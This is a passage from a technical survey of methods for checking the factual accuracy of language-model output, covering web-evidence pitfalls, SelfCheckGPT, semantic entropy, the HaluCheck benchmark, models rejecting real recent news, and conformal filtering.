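A model's mistake can end up on a website and later be retrieved as evidence that the mistake is true, a problem called circular sourcing. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) describes a Washington Post investigation published around the November midterms. AI-generated voter guides contained fictional races, misidentified candidates and wrong congressional districts, and some chatbots repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. A verifier checking such a chatbot's claim about a race could search the web, find the same website and return "supported".

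Counting pages makes this worse. If an invented race appears on six sites that copied one another, a rule like RealTiCheck's threshold will count six pieces of evidence when there is only one. Restricting the search to vetted publishers helps, and a careful checker would also trace each report to its source.

Chatbots differ in how often they rely on poor sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited non-credible ones more often on sensitive topics. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened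 in London's affairs, linking to fake news articles as evidence.

### Pages that give away the verdict

A web search may also find an article in which a fact-checker has already judged the claim. This helps a user who wants the answer, but it undermines a test of the verifier, which can simply copy the verdict. Niwa and colleagues kept two fact-checking sites off their allowlist for this reason. RealTiCheck's use of day-old claims also reduces the risk, since fact-checkers often need hours or days to publish. Claims extracted from a model's output seldom have such an article, so a verifier's success on famous falsehoods may not carry over to them.

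*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search brought only moderate gains, although PolitiFact's articles were online. When the researchers gave the models PolitiFact's own summaries, macro-F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The 0.90 measures how well models read a conclusion that somebody else has reached, so it doesn't show how they would do on a claim nobody has examined.

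Full Fact saw the same effect as it happened. From February 2026, its reporters put questions to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months. Most involved pictures or videos, which the claim checkers described so far do not handle. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane, but all three gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. A test built from that claim today would measure whether a model can find Full Fact's article.

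Models sometimes still gave wrong answers after a fact-check was published. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth as real. Grok had invented a remark by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, it dropped the remark but denied that he was the mayor. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be used to calculate an error rate.

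Google objected that the trial had used outdated models through a channel for developers. This is a reasonable objection, and OpenAI made a similar one about ChatGPT. Google also reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The retest is weaker evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company about the trial's findings, when the fact-checks behind those findings were already online.

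### Facts that change

Old pages stay on the web after the facts change. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions whose answers change quickly. GPT-5.4 did best overall, with 48.6% of its answers correct from memory and 70.1% with web search.

To find the cause of the remaining failures, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary evidence. They then gave the model only the right pages and, if it succeeded, added the other search results back in. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main problem arose after the search. They could answer from the right pages alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were also present.

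Choosing the newest page can fail, although it would usually have worked on two earlier test sets, where nearly all the misleading pages were older than the right one. Hu, Singh and colleagues give the example of a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards at the Grammys. Pages from before February 2024 list two sound engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, as tied at four. If an unreliable site republishes that information in 2026, the outdated answer will have a recent date. A genuine page from 2026 can also mislead by naming Taylor Swift as the record holder among artists, which answers a narrower question. A checker therefore has to establish when a statement was true and exactly what it covers, and the page's date is not enough to determine either.

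Test sets go out of date in the same way. In 76% of the reference-answer errors the researchers inspected, the correct answer had changed since the reference was written. In another 10%, the cited page no longer supported the answer.

### Answers that change from day to day

Chatbots sometimes change their answers even when the facts haven't changed. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's 2026 chatbot benchmark, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

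Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or did not reflect a policy change. Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A single verdict from a search-equipped model therefore reflects only one run on one day. If a second run disagrees, the fact may have changed, the search may have returned different pages, or the model may have answered differently from the same pages. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the date and the pages used. Running the check twice on the same stored pages shows how much of the variation comes from the model.

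Several chatbots also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. "NHS prescriptions are free" is true in Wales but false for most working-age adults in England, so a verifier could find an official page supporting either verdict. Decontextualisation has to add the place as well as the date so that the claim has a single correct verdict.

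## SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy and HaluCheck: checking claims without a reference

Reference-free checks either test whether a model's repeated answers agree or ask a model whether a claim is true. Both are easy to set up because they need no search engine or document collection, but they can only draw on what the model learned in training.

### SelfCheckGPT: comparing repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact well tends to repeat it, while invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this into a test. Their program gives the original prompt to the same model 20 more times, with the randomness turned up, and compares each sentence of the first response with the 20 new ones. In the most accurate version, ChatGPT reads the new responses one at a time and answers whether each supports the sentence. The score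 for sentence *i* is

*S*(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σ *x*ₙ,

where *N* is the number of new responses and *x*ₙ is 0 if response *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if ChatGPT answers neither yes nor no. Suppose a model writes that a certain chemist was born in Leeds. If 4 of the 20 new biographies support this, 15 do not and 1 produces an unusable answer, the score is 15.5/20, or 0.775, which is suspicious.

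Manakul and colleagues also tried comparisons that need less computation. One uses an entailment model, and another only counts words, scoring each sentence by whichever of its words appears least often in the new responses.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, most of them about people. Annotators judged 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences entirely wrong, 33.1% partly wrong and 27.0% accurate. The table shows average precision, in percent, as the program flags more sentences. The middle column covers entirely wrong sentences, excluding passages invented from start to finish.

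| Method | Finding any wrong sentence | Finding entirely wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| 20 new responses, entailment model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| 20 new responses, ChatGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Real Wikipedia paragraph, ChatGPT | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The 93.4 in the first column is only 20.4 points above the score for guessing, which is 73.0 because GPT-3 got almost three-quarters of the sentences wrong. In the middle column, where errors are rarer, precision averages only 53.2. Current models make far fewer errors than GPT-3, so precision on their output would probably be lower still.

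In the last row, the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article replaces the 20 new responses. Even this short reference was clearly better than the responses for identifying both entirely wrong sentences and accurate ones.

The method works almost as well with four responses as with twenty. The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the annotators' scores for whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76.

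SelfCheckGPT has trouble with true details that a model seldom mentions. If only one biography in 20 includes the chemist's birthplace, the other 19 do not support it, and the sentence gets a high score even if it is right. The entailment version handles omissions no better because it ignores the probability of "neutral" and compares only entailment with contradiction. When a new response does not mention the birthplace, the score depends on two very small probabilities.

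### Semantic entropy: counting meanings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this problem by repeatedly asking a specific question instead of requesting a whole biography. They look for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model given the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers with the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes with KRAS G12D.

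Answers can differ in wording without differing in meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are one answer, and a program that compared the strings would count three. The method therefore has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, as judged by an entailment model or a general language model.
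3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If *P*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

The full version calculates *P*(*c*) from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each answer. A simpler version, which works about as well, uses the share of the answers in each group. Suppose a model names the chemist's birthplace ten times, answering Leeds five times, York three times and Hull twice. Then

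SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.

| Ten answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|
| All different | 2.30 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All the same and right | 0 |
| All the same and wrong | 0 |

The last two rows are identical because the formula measures only agreement.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple maths, with open models from 2023. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had a 0.790 probability of rating a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. The probability was 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.698 for showing the model its sampled answers and asking whether the main one was true.

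Grouping can go wrong too. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### Claims in long answers

Farquhar and colleagues first have a language model split a biography into claims. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer. The model that wrote the biography then answers each question three times. For each question, the program calculates the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averages the results over the six questions.

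They tried this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, 45 of which were wrong. The method separated right claims from wrong ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total, not counting the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Most of its mistakes came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

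There is a cheaper way to measure a model's uncertainty if the provider reveals the probabilities behind each word. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, calculate the entropy of the model's choice at every token of a single answer. They then look up the average and the highest value in a distribution *F* built from answers known to be correct, where *F*(*h*) is the share of tokens with an entropy of *h* or less. The score is

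CES = √(*F*(average entropy) × *F*(highest entropy)).

If the average is higher than 64% of the reference tokens and the highest value exceeds all of them, the score is √(0.64 × 1), or 0.8. On eight sets of questions and ten models, Villani and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that sample five or more answers. A company that checks thousands of answers a day could therefore save a lot of computation by using it. But because the score measures uncertainty, a confident mistake will still score low.

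### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied confident mistakes directly. They called an error self-consistent if the model's first answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested how well several methods told wrong answers from right ones, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

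The failure follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Scores can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary across samples, and those answers look more suspicious than the repeated errors.

Tan and colleagues compared nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models and found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a small model makes 60 inconsistent and 40 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 20 and 40, the share of errors that repeated sampling can't reveal rises from 40% to 67%, even though the larger model is more accurate. The models date from 2024 and the trend may not continue unchanged, but it is a reason to trust agreement between samples less as models improve.

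A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations. Combined with a similar classifier on the first model, and trained on the same kind of questions, it scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on self-consistent errors. The method requires open models and labelled examples. Someone without either can still ask a model from another company the same question and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both models may have learned the same misconception from the web.

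### A document's author cannot be resampled

Asking a model the same question repeatedly tests the model that answers. The results apply to the text if a model wrote it from memory and the checker can rerun that model with the same prompt. When a claim comes from an existing document, the checker cannot rerun its author. A checking model can answer questions about the subject, but the consistency of its answers shows only what that model has learned.

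For example, a checking model without access to the migraine report from the beginning would give varying answers when asked how many adults the trial enrolled, although the report's figure of 240 is correct. It would answer "Canberra" every time when asked for the capital of Australia, although the report names Sydney. A check based only on whether the answers agree with each other would therefore flag the correct enrollment figure and pass the false claim about Sydney.

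Farquhar and colleagues' method for long answers does slightly better because it includes the original claim. Three answers of "Canberra" and one claim of "Sydney" form groups of three and one, with an entropy of 0.56 nats. Three different guesses about the size of the trial, plus the correct figure, form four groups with an entropy of 1.39 nats, so the method would still rate the correct figure as more suspicious than the false capital. For existing documents, it makes more sense to compare the model's answers with the claim and use the agreement among those answers only to decide whether the model has learned anything relevant.

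Manakul and colleagues saw a related problem when they scored GPT-3's sentences by the average word probabilities of LLaMA 30B instead of GPT-3's own. Average precision for detecting wrong sentences fell from 83.2 to 75.4, close to the 73.0 expected from random guessing. They attribute this to differences in how models phrase things, which can lead LLaMA to assign a low probability to an ordinary sentence.

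Someone who used a model to extract the data can run the extraction again on the same document, and figures that change between runs are worth checking. But the document itself can serve as a reference, and checking each figure against it gives stronger evidence than another run.

### HaluCheck: asking a model outright

In the second approach, a program asks a model in a single call whether the claim is true, without providing evidence. The prompt may describe what to look for. The one in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists contradictions of widely known facts, internal inconsistency and "suspiciously specific details", such as invented names, dates and statistics. Specific details are a poor sign of hallucination in extracted data, which consists largely of names, dates and statistics.

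Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, built HaluCheck to test how well language models detect hallucinations. It contains about 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese. For the main part, language models altered Wikipedia passages and answers from existing question sets by swapping names, changing numbers or adding invented details. The model under test has to label each text as containing a hallucination, free of hallucinations, or "uncertain". If it finds a hallucination, it must copy out the wrong words and correct them. Another part of HaluCheck uses action logs from AI agents, where the evidence is in the log itself.

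"Uncertain" earns half a point, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. This makes the published accuracy hard to interpret, because it combines correct answers with half credit for "uncertain" ones. The fourth column below shows how often each model was right when it gave a definite answer. The last column is the F1 for locating the wrong words. All figures are for English.

| Model | Published accuracy | "Uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict | Locating errors (F1) |
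|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 61.8% | 27.1% | 66% | 0.28 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the 14 models in both languages, scoring 84.4% in Chinese. Most of the others scored between 50% and about 72%. GPT-5 Mini's published accuracy looks mediocre, but it gave verdicts on fewer than half of the texts, and about 84% of those verdicts were right. A user who can check the remaining texts some other way might prefer it to GPT-5.4, which gave more verdicts but got a quarter of them wrong. Qiu and colleagues did not test a Claude model. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, would probably do better than any of those tested.

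Locating an error was harder than detecting that there was one. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of 0.73 for locating errors. When it located one, its correction was right 86% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.4. A reference-free checker is therefore a poor tool for automatic corrections, since the model may replace a wrong date with another wrong date.

The passages may also make detection look easier than it is in practice, because many contain several errors. One example from the "subtle" group, about the song "There! I've Said It Again", has a wrong co-writer, two wrong dates, a wrong record number, a wrong number of weeks and an invented magazine citation. A model needs to notice only one of these to label the passage correctly, which may be why models, on average, flagged more of the "subtle" passages (82%) than of the "moderate" ones (77%). Someone checking one atomic claim at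 a time has to catch each error separately.

Models that were better at detecting HaluCheck's artificial errors also tended to be better at detecting real ones. Qiu and colleagues ran the same 14 models on existing collections of hallucinations that models had produced on their own, and accuracy on the English texts correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on HaluCheck. Models that write more accurate descriptions were also better at locating errors, with a correlation of 0.83 on Chinese texts. Writing and checking seem to draw on the same memory, so a model is likely to be a weak checker on the subjects where it makes mistakes.

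### What reasoning and web search add

Five Qwen3 models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors in the altered passages when Qiu and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning. In one example, a passage stated that Samsung's television service ran on the webOS operating system. The model's reasoning included the facts that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen.

Adding web search results generally helped more than reasoning did. Weaker models gained the most from search but could still do worse than the best models without it, partly because they made poor use of incomplete or irrelevant pages. A check that uses search results is no longer reference-free, and the gain from search measures what the model's memory lacked.

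Training gave less reliable gains. Two Qwen3 models trained on 5,000 HaluCheck examples improved on HaluCheck's own test but got worse on English texts and agent logs from other datasets, presumably because they had learned to recognise HaluCheck's style of error.

### Invented names and unfamiliar ones

HaluCheck also has 500 texts in each language about people, places and institutions that do not exist. One describes lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell". Every text in this part is fabricated, and Qiu and colleagues report each model's recall, again with half a point for "uncertain":

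recall = (flagged + 0.5 × uncertain) / all.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, did not accept any of the 500 invented English texts as genuine. It answered "uncertain" for 93.2% of them and flagged the other 6.8% outright. Its recall was only 53.4% because each "uncertain" answer counted as half, so those answers contributed 46.6 points. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model | Published recall | Flagged | "Uncertain" | Accepted |
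|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0% | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.9% | 57.8% | 42.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9% | 87.8% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.9% | 94.8% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Qwen3 8B has the highest recall in the table because it flagged text readily, not because it had any knowledge of the fictional kingdoms. On the altered passages, its accuracy was 53.8%, hardly better than answering "uncertain" every time.

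The set can't show whether a model can tell invented subjects from obscure ones, because it contains no real but obscure subjects. A program that flagged every unfamiliar name would have perfect recall on this set but would be useless for checking a report on a small clinical trial. To test for this distinction, researchers would have to pair each invented subject with a real one that is about as obscure, and report the false alarm rate on the real ones.

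The instructions also affect the result. One of the three worked examples in the prompt describes a regional novelist who received a literary prize in 1987, and the answer given is "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 followed that example and lost half a point each time. "Uncertain" seems the right answer for a name a model has never encountered, so the low recall of these two models may be a sign of good judgement.

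But this caution did not hold on the Chinese texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 53.4% of them outright and accepted 2.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 21.6%, compared with 0.6% in English. The Chinese texts are not translations of the English ones, so the content may explain part of the difference. Still, a checker tested only in English could behave differently on documents in another language.

Reasoning raised recall on the invented subjects and reduced the number of "uncertain" answers. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence. The set contains no real subjects, so it is impossible to tell whether that confidence is justified. Longer reasoning gives a model no new information about a name that was never in its training data.

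### True events that models reject

News is the most important kind of true information that is unfamiliar to a model. A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so a real event after that date can look just like an invented one.

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

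Wired blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly, so CJR attributes the error to ChatGPT being inconsistent about when it searches. Both explanations can be right, because the missing knowledge made the error possible and a search would have prevented it. A checker that is supposed to use the web should record whether it did.

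In *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026), a small company describes a similar case, in which a program in its news filter flagged an Anthropic announcement as probably invented. The announcement concerned a standard that lets AI agents operate laboratory equipment, and it said that the time needed to re-lock a quantum computer's laser had fallen from 150 seconds to 6. That detail looked too odd to be real, which is the reasoning that the prompt about "suspiciously specific details" encourages. Opening Anthropic's page showed that the announcement was real. Earlier, a panel of models at the same company had unanimously rejected a genuine finding because the models treated its dates as being in the future. Telling the models the current date stopped those rejections.

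These are single cases, so they show that the error happens but not how often. Studies of recent claims in general disagree about whether models judge them less accurately. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply on claims from after the models' knowledge cutoff. But in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 80.5% of the claims from after its cutoff and 72.6% of the earlier ones.

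One reason may be that checking a recent claim does not always require recent knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that many claims in fact-checks published after a model's cutoff concern older events or policies, or can be settled by combining older facts. False claims about new events can also be implausible on general grounds, such as a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged invented claims about events after its cutoff and named the basis for each verdict. Of the 240 false claims selected for the main study, it had cited general knowledge for 122, no reliable basis for 108 and recall of specific facts for only one.

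The mix of true and false claims could explain the rest. Fact-checkers mostly publish verdicts on false claims, so a model that rejects whatever it does not recognise will look accurate on a collection of recent fact-checks. On a list of extracted facts, most of which are true, the same model would wrongly reject many of them. A useful test would mix real events from after the model's training cutoff with equally surprising invented ones, and report how often the model rejects the real ones.

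### The same answers checked with and without evidence

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared methods that use evidence with methods that don't, on the same answers, all written by Llama 3.1 8B. In their main test, ScientistQA, a model has to choose between two scientists using clues. The researchers gave the scientists' full profiles to MiniCheck, the small verifier trained to compare claims with documents, while SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy had only repeated answers. The figures are again the probability that a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. The middle column covers questions where a separate test had shown that Llama possessed the relevant facts. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, for which there were no profiles.

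| Method | ScientistQA | ScientistQA, facts known | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.518 | 0.503 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.790 |
| Removing clues | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.747 |
| MiniCheck, basic version | 0.809 | 0.717 | 0.558 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive version | 0.987 | 0.926 | 0.506 |

On ScientistQA, repeated answers were almost no help, while evidence was nearly decisive. The contrastive version presumably did better because it compares the support for both candidates. This is the best case for evidence because the profiles contained the necessary facts, which a search may miss.

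The ranking reversed on the maths problems. No document states the answer to a newly written sum, but a model that makes a mistake in one attempt often gets a different result in the next, and SelfCheckGPT can detect the difference. Semantic entropy also compares repeated attempts, yet it did no better than guessing on these problems. Perhaps the wording of worked solutions varies too much for its grouping step to match those that agree.

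A question about two musicians illustrates why Llama could repeat a mistake even when it had the facts. The clues are that the person recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was never associated with a group called the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Eric Clapton and leaves Rod Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues think a strong association between Clapton and the record company outweighed the clue that excluded him. Such an association affects every sample, so the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

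Their own method, in the third row, removes the most influential clue and measures how the model's preference changes. Removing a misleading clue behind a wrong answer often leads the model to the right one, while removing the decisive clue behind a right answer usually leaves it without a clear preference. This catches many errors without any documents, but it requires access to the model's internals, labelled answers for training, and a rival answer for comparison.

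Tong and colleagues sort errors into four kinds and argue that each needs a different check. The shares below are for Llama's errors on ScientistQA and TriviaQA. The researchers adapted the sorting rules to each dataset, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Kind of error | Most suitable check | ScientistQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact and guesses | Repeated answers, or evidence | 43.0% | 37.4% |
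| The model has learned something false | Evidence | 5.4% | 47.6% |
| A misleading clue outweighs what the model has learned | Removing clues | 34.7% | 11.2% |
| The reasoning varies from one attempt to the next | Repeated answers | 15.3% | 2.4% |

Almost half of the trivia errors came from false knowledge, which a model can repeat every time. Tong and colleagues needed the correct answers to sort the errors, so a user without a reference cannot tell which kind of error to expect or which of these checks to run.

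## Conformal filtering: deciding which claims to release, correct or send to a person

A verdict is useful only once someone has decided what to do with the claim. Suppose a language model extracts 1,000 claims, 5% of them false, and the verifier flags 40 of the 50 false claims (80% recall) and 95 of the 950 correct ones (a 10% false alarm rate), 135 in total. If the other 865 are released, 10 of them (about 1.2%) will be false.

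Deleting every flagged claim would therefore remove 95 correct claims along with the 40 false ones. A person working at the pace of the clinicians who labelled VeriFact's data, two and a half minutes per claim, would need about five and a half hours to review the 135 flagged claims and 42 hours to review all 1,000.

The table shows what the same verifier does when the share of false claims changes.

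| Share of claims that are false | Flagged | False among the flagged | Released | False among the released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 (7%) | 893 | 2 (0.2%) |
| 5% | 135 | 40 (30%) | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 20% | 240 | 160 (67%) | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
| 40% | 380 | 320 (84%) | 620 | 80 (12.9%) |

When 1% of claims are false, nearly all the flags are false alarms. At 40%, most flags are right, but one in eight of the released claims is false, so passing the check gives little assurance. The number of flags is a poor guide to the share of false claims, since it rises only from 107 to 135 when that share goes from 1% to 5%. Checking a random sample by hand is more informative. A sample of 200 claims would contain, on average, about 2 false ones at 1% and 10 at 5%.

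### How conformal filtering sets the threshold

Many verifiers give each claim a score, and someone has to choose the score below which to withhold a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to choose it so that a set share of documents contains no false claims after filtering. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to turn a model's scores into a guarantee about its errors. The procedure has five steps:

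1. Collect calibration documents like those the system will handle later. Split each one into claims and have people label every claim as correct or incorrect.
2. Score the claims, with higher scores for those more likely to be correct.
3. For each calibration document, find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims.
4. Sort the thresholds of all *n* documents from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉. Here *α* is the share of documents that may contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up.
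5. In every new document, drop the claims that score below this threshold.

Suppose a calibration document has five claims that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the claims at 0.6 and 0.2 are false. The highest-scoring false claim determines the threshold for the whole document, so the lowest safe threshold is just above 0.6. This threshold also removes the correct claim at 0.5.

With 99 calibration documents and an error allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the program uses the 90th smallest threshold. This would remove every false claim from 90 of the calibration documents and leave at least one in each of the other nine. If a new document resembles these, its own lowest safe threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 documents. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and in that case the chosen threshold is high enough.

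The guarantee holds for any score, but with a bad score the filter has to remove more of the correct claims to meet it. Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by having GPT-4 write five more answers to the same prompt and counting how many supported the claim, much as SelfCheckGPT does.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that, for a new document,

*P*(every claim that remains is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*.

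The conformal guarantee applies to whole documents. With an error allowance of 10%, up to one document in ten may contain false claims, with no limit on the number of false claims in each. The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold overall while failing for one subject or one group of users. A document counts as correct even if the filter has removed all its claims.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a company would normally calibrate once and keep the threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 documents into calibration and test halves, the share of error-free documents had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 documents. With 99 calibration documents, the standard theory implies the true rate for a fixed threshold would vary by about 3 points around the target.

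The main assumption is that calibration documents and new documents are exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same pool in any order. A new model, a new prompt or a different kind of report can violate this assumption. The guarantee also depends on how claims are labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct, so an opinion such as "the drug was a breakthrough" would not count as an error.

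As a last step, their program had GPT-4 turn the remaining claims back into prose. The guarantee assumes that this step adds and removes nothing. A table of extracted data doesn't need to be turned back into prose.

Filtering can remove a lot of text. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors before filtering, and raising that to about 80% meant removing roughly half of the claims. Around 75% of answers to search questions were free of errors at the start, and a gain of 15 points meant removing about a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the same gain meant removing about a tenth. Some documents lost all their claims, including a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, which was replaced by a suggestion to use a search engine.

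### Keeping more of the text

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, aimed to make the guarantee more even and to keep more of the text. They found that with a single threshold, biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers contained errors more often than the target allowed. Their method adjusts the threshold to features of the question and answer, so it removes more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. They also trained a program to combine four existing scores, which raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% on medical questions with a 90% target.

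Their second method lets the guarantee vary from answer to answer. For a question about how often people need the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The stated probabilities were accurate on average, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. But a 63% guarantee allows up to a 37% chance that the answer still contains a false claim. For medical advice, it is better to send such an answer to a reviewer than to release it with the probability attached.

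*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called MACI, which combines three language models' estimates of the probability that each claim is true. MACI ranks the claims from most to least probable and keeps them as long as the product of their probabilities doesn't fall below a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the product is 0.92 after three claims and 0.74 after four, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three. MACI calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions.

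The table shows the share of claims that each method kept with a 90% target.

| Dataset | Single threshold | Method of Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Questions from experts | 13% | 17% | 15% |

On the experts' questions, the middle method kept slightly more than MACI but left only 85% of answers free of errors, so it missed the target. The single-threshold figures may be unusually low. Cherian and colleagues started from 24% on medical questions from the same collection, although they used a different score and different answers.

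Separate thresholds also made the guarantee hold more evenly across groups. With an 80% target on the medical questions, a single threshold left 84% of the low-risk answers free of errors but only 73% of the high-risk ones. With MACI's separate thresholds, the figures were 79% and 80%. However, each group needs its own labelled documents, so finer groups require more labelling.

### Tests of the guarantee

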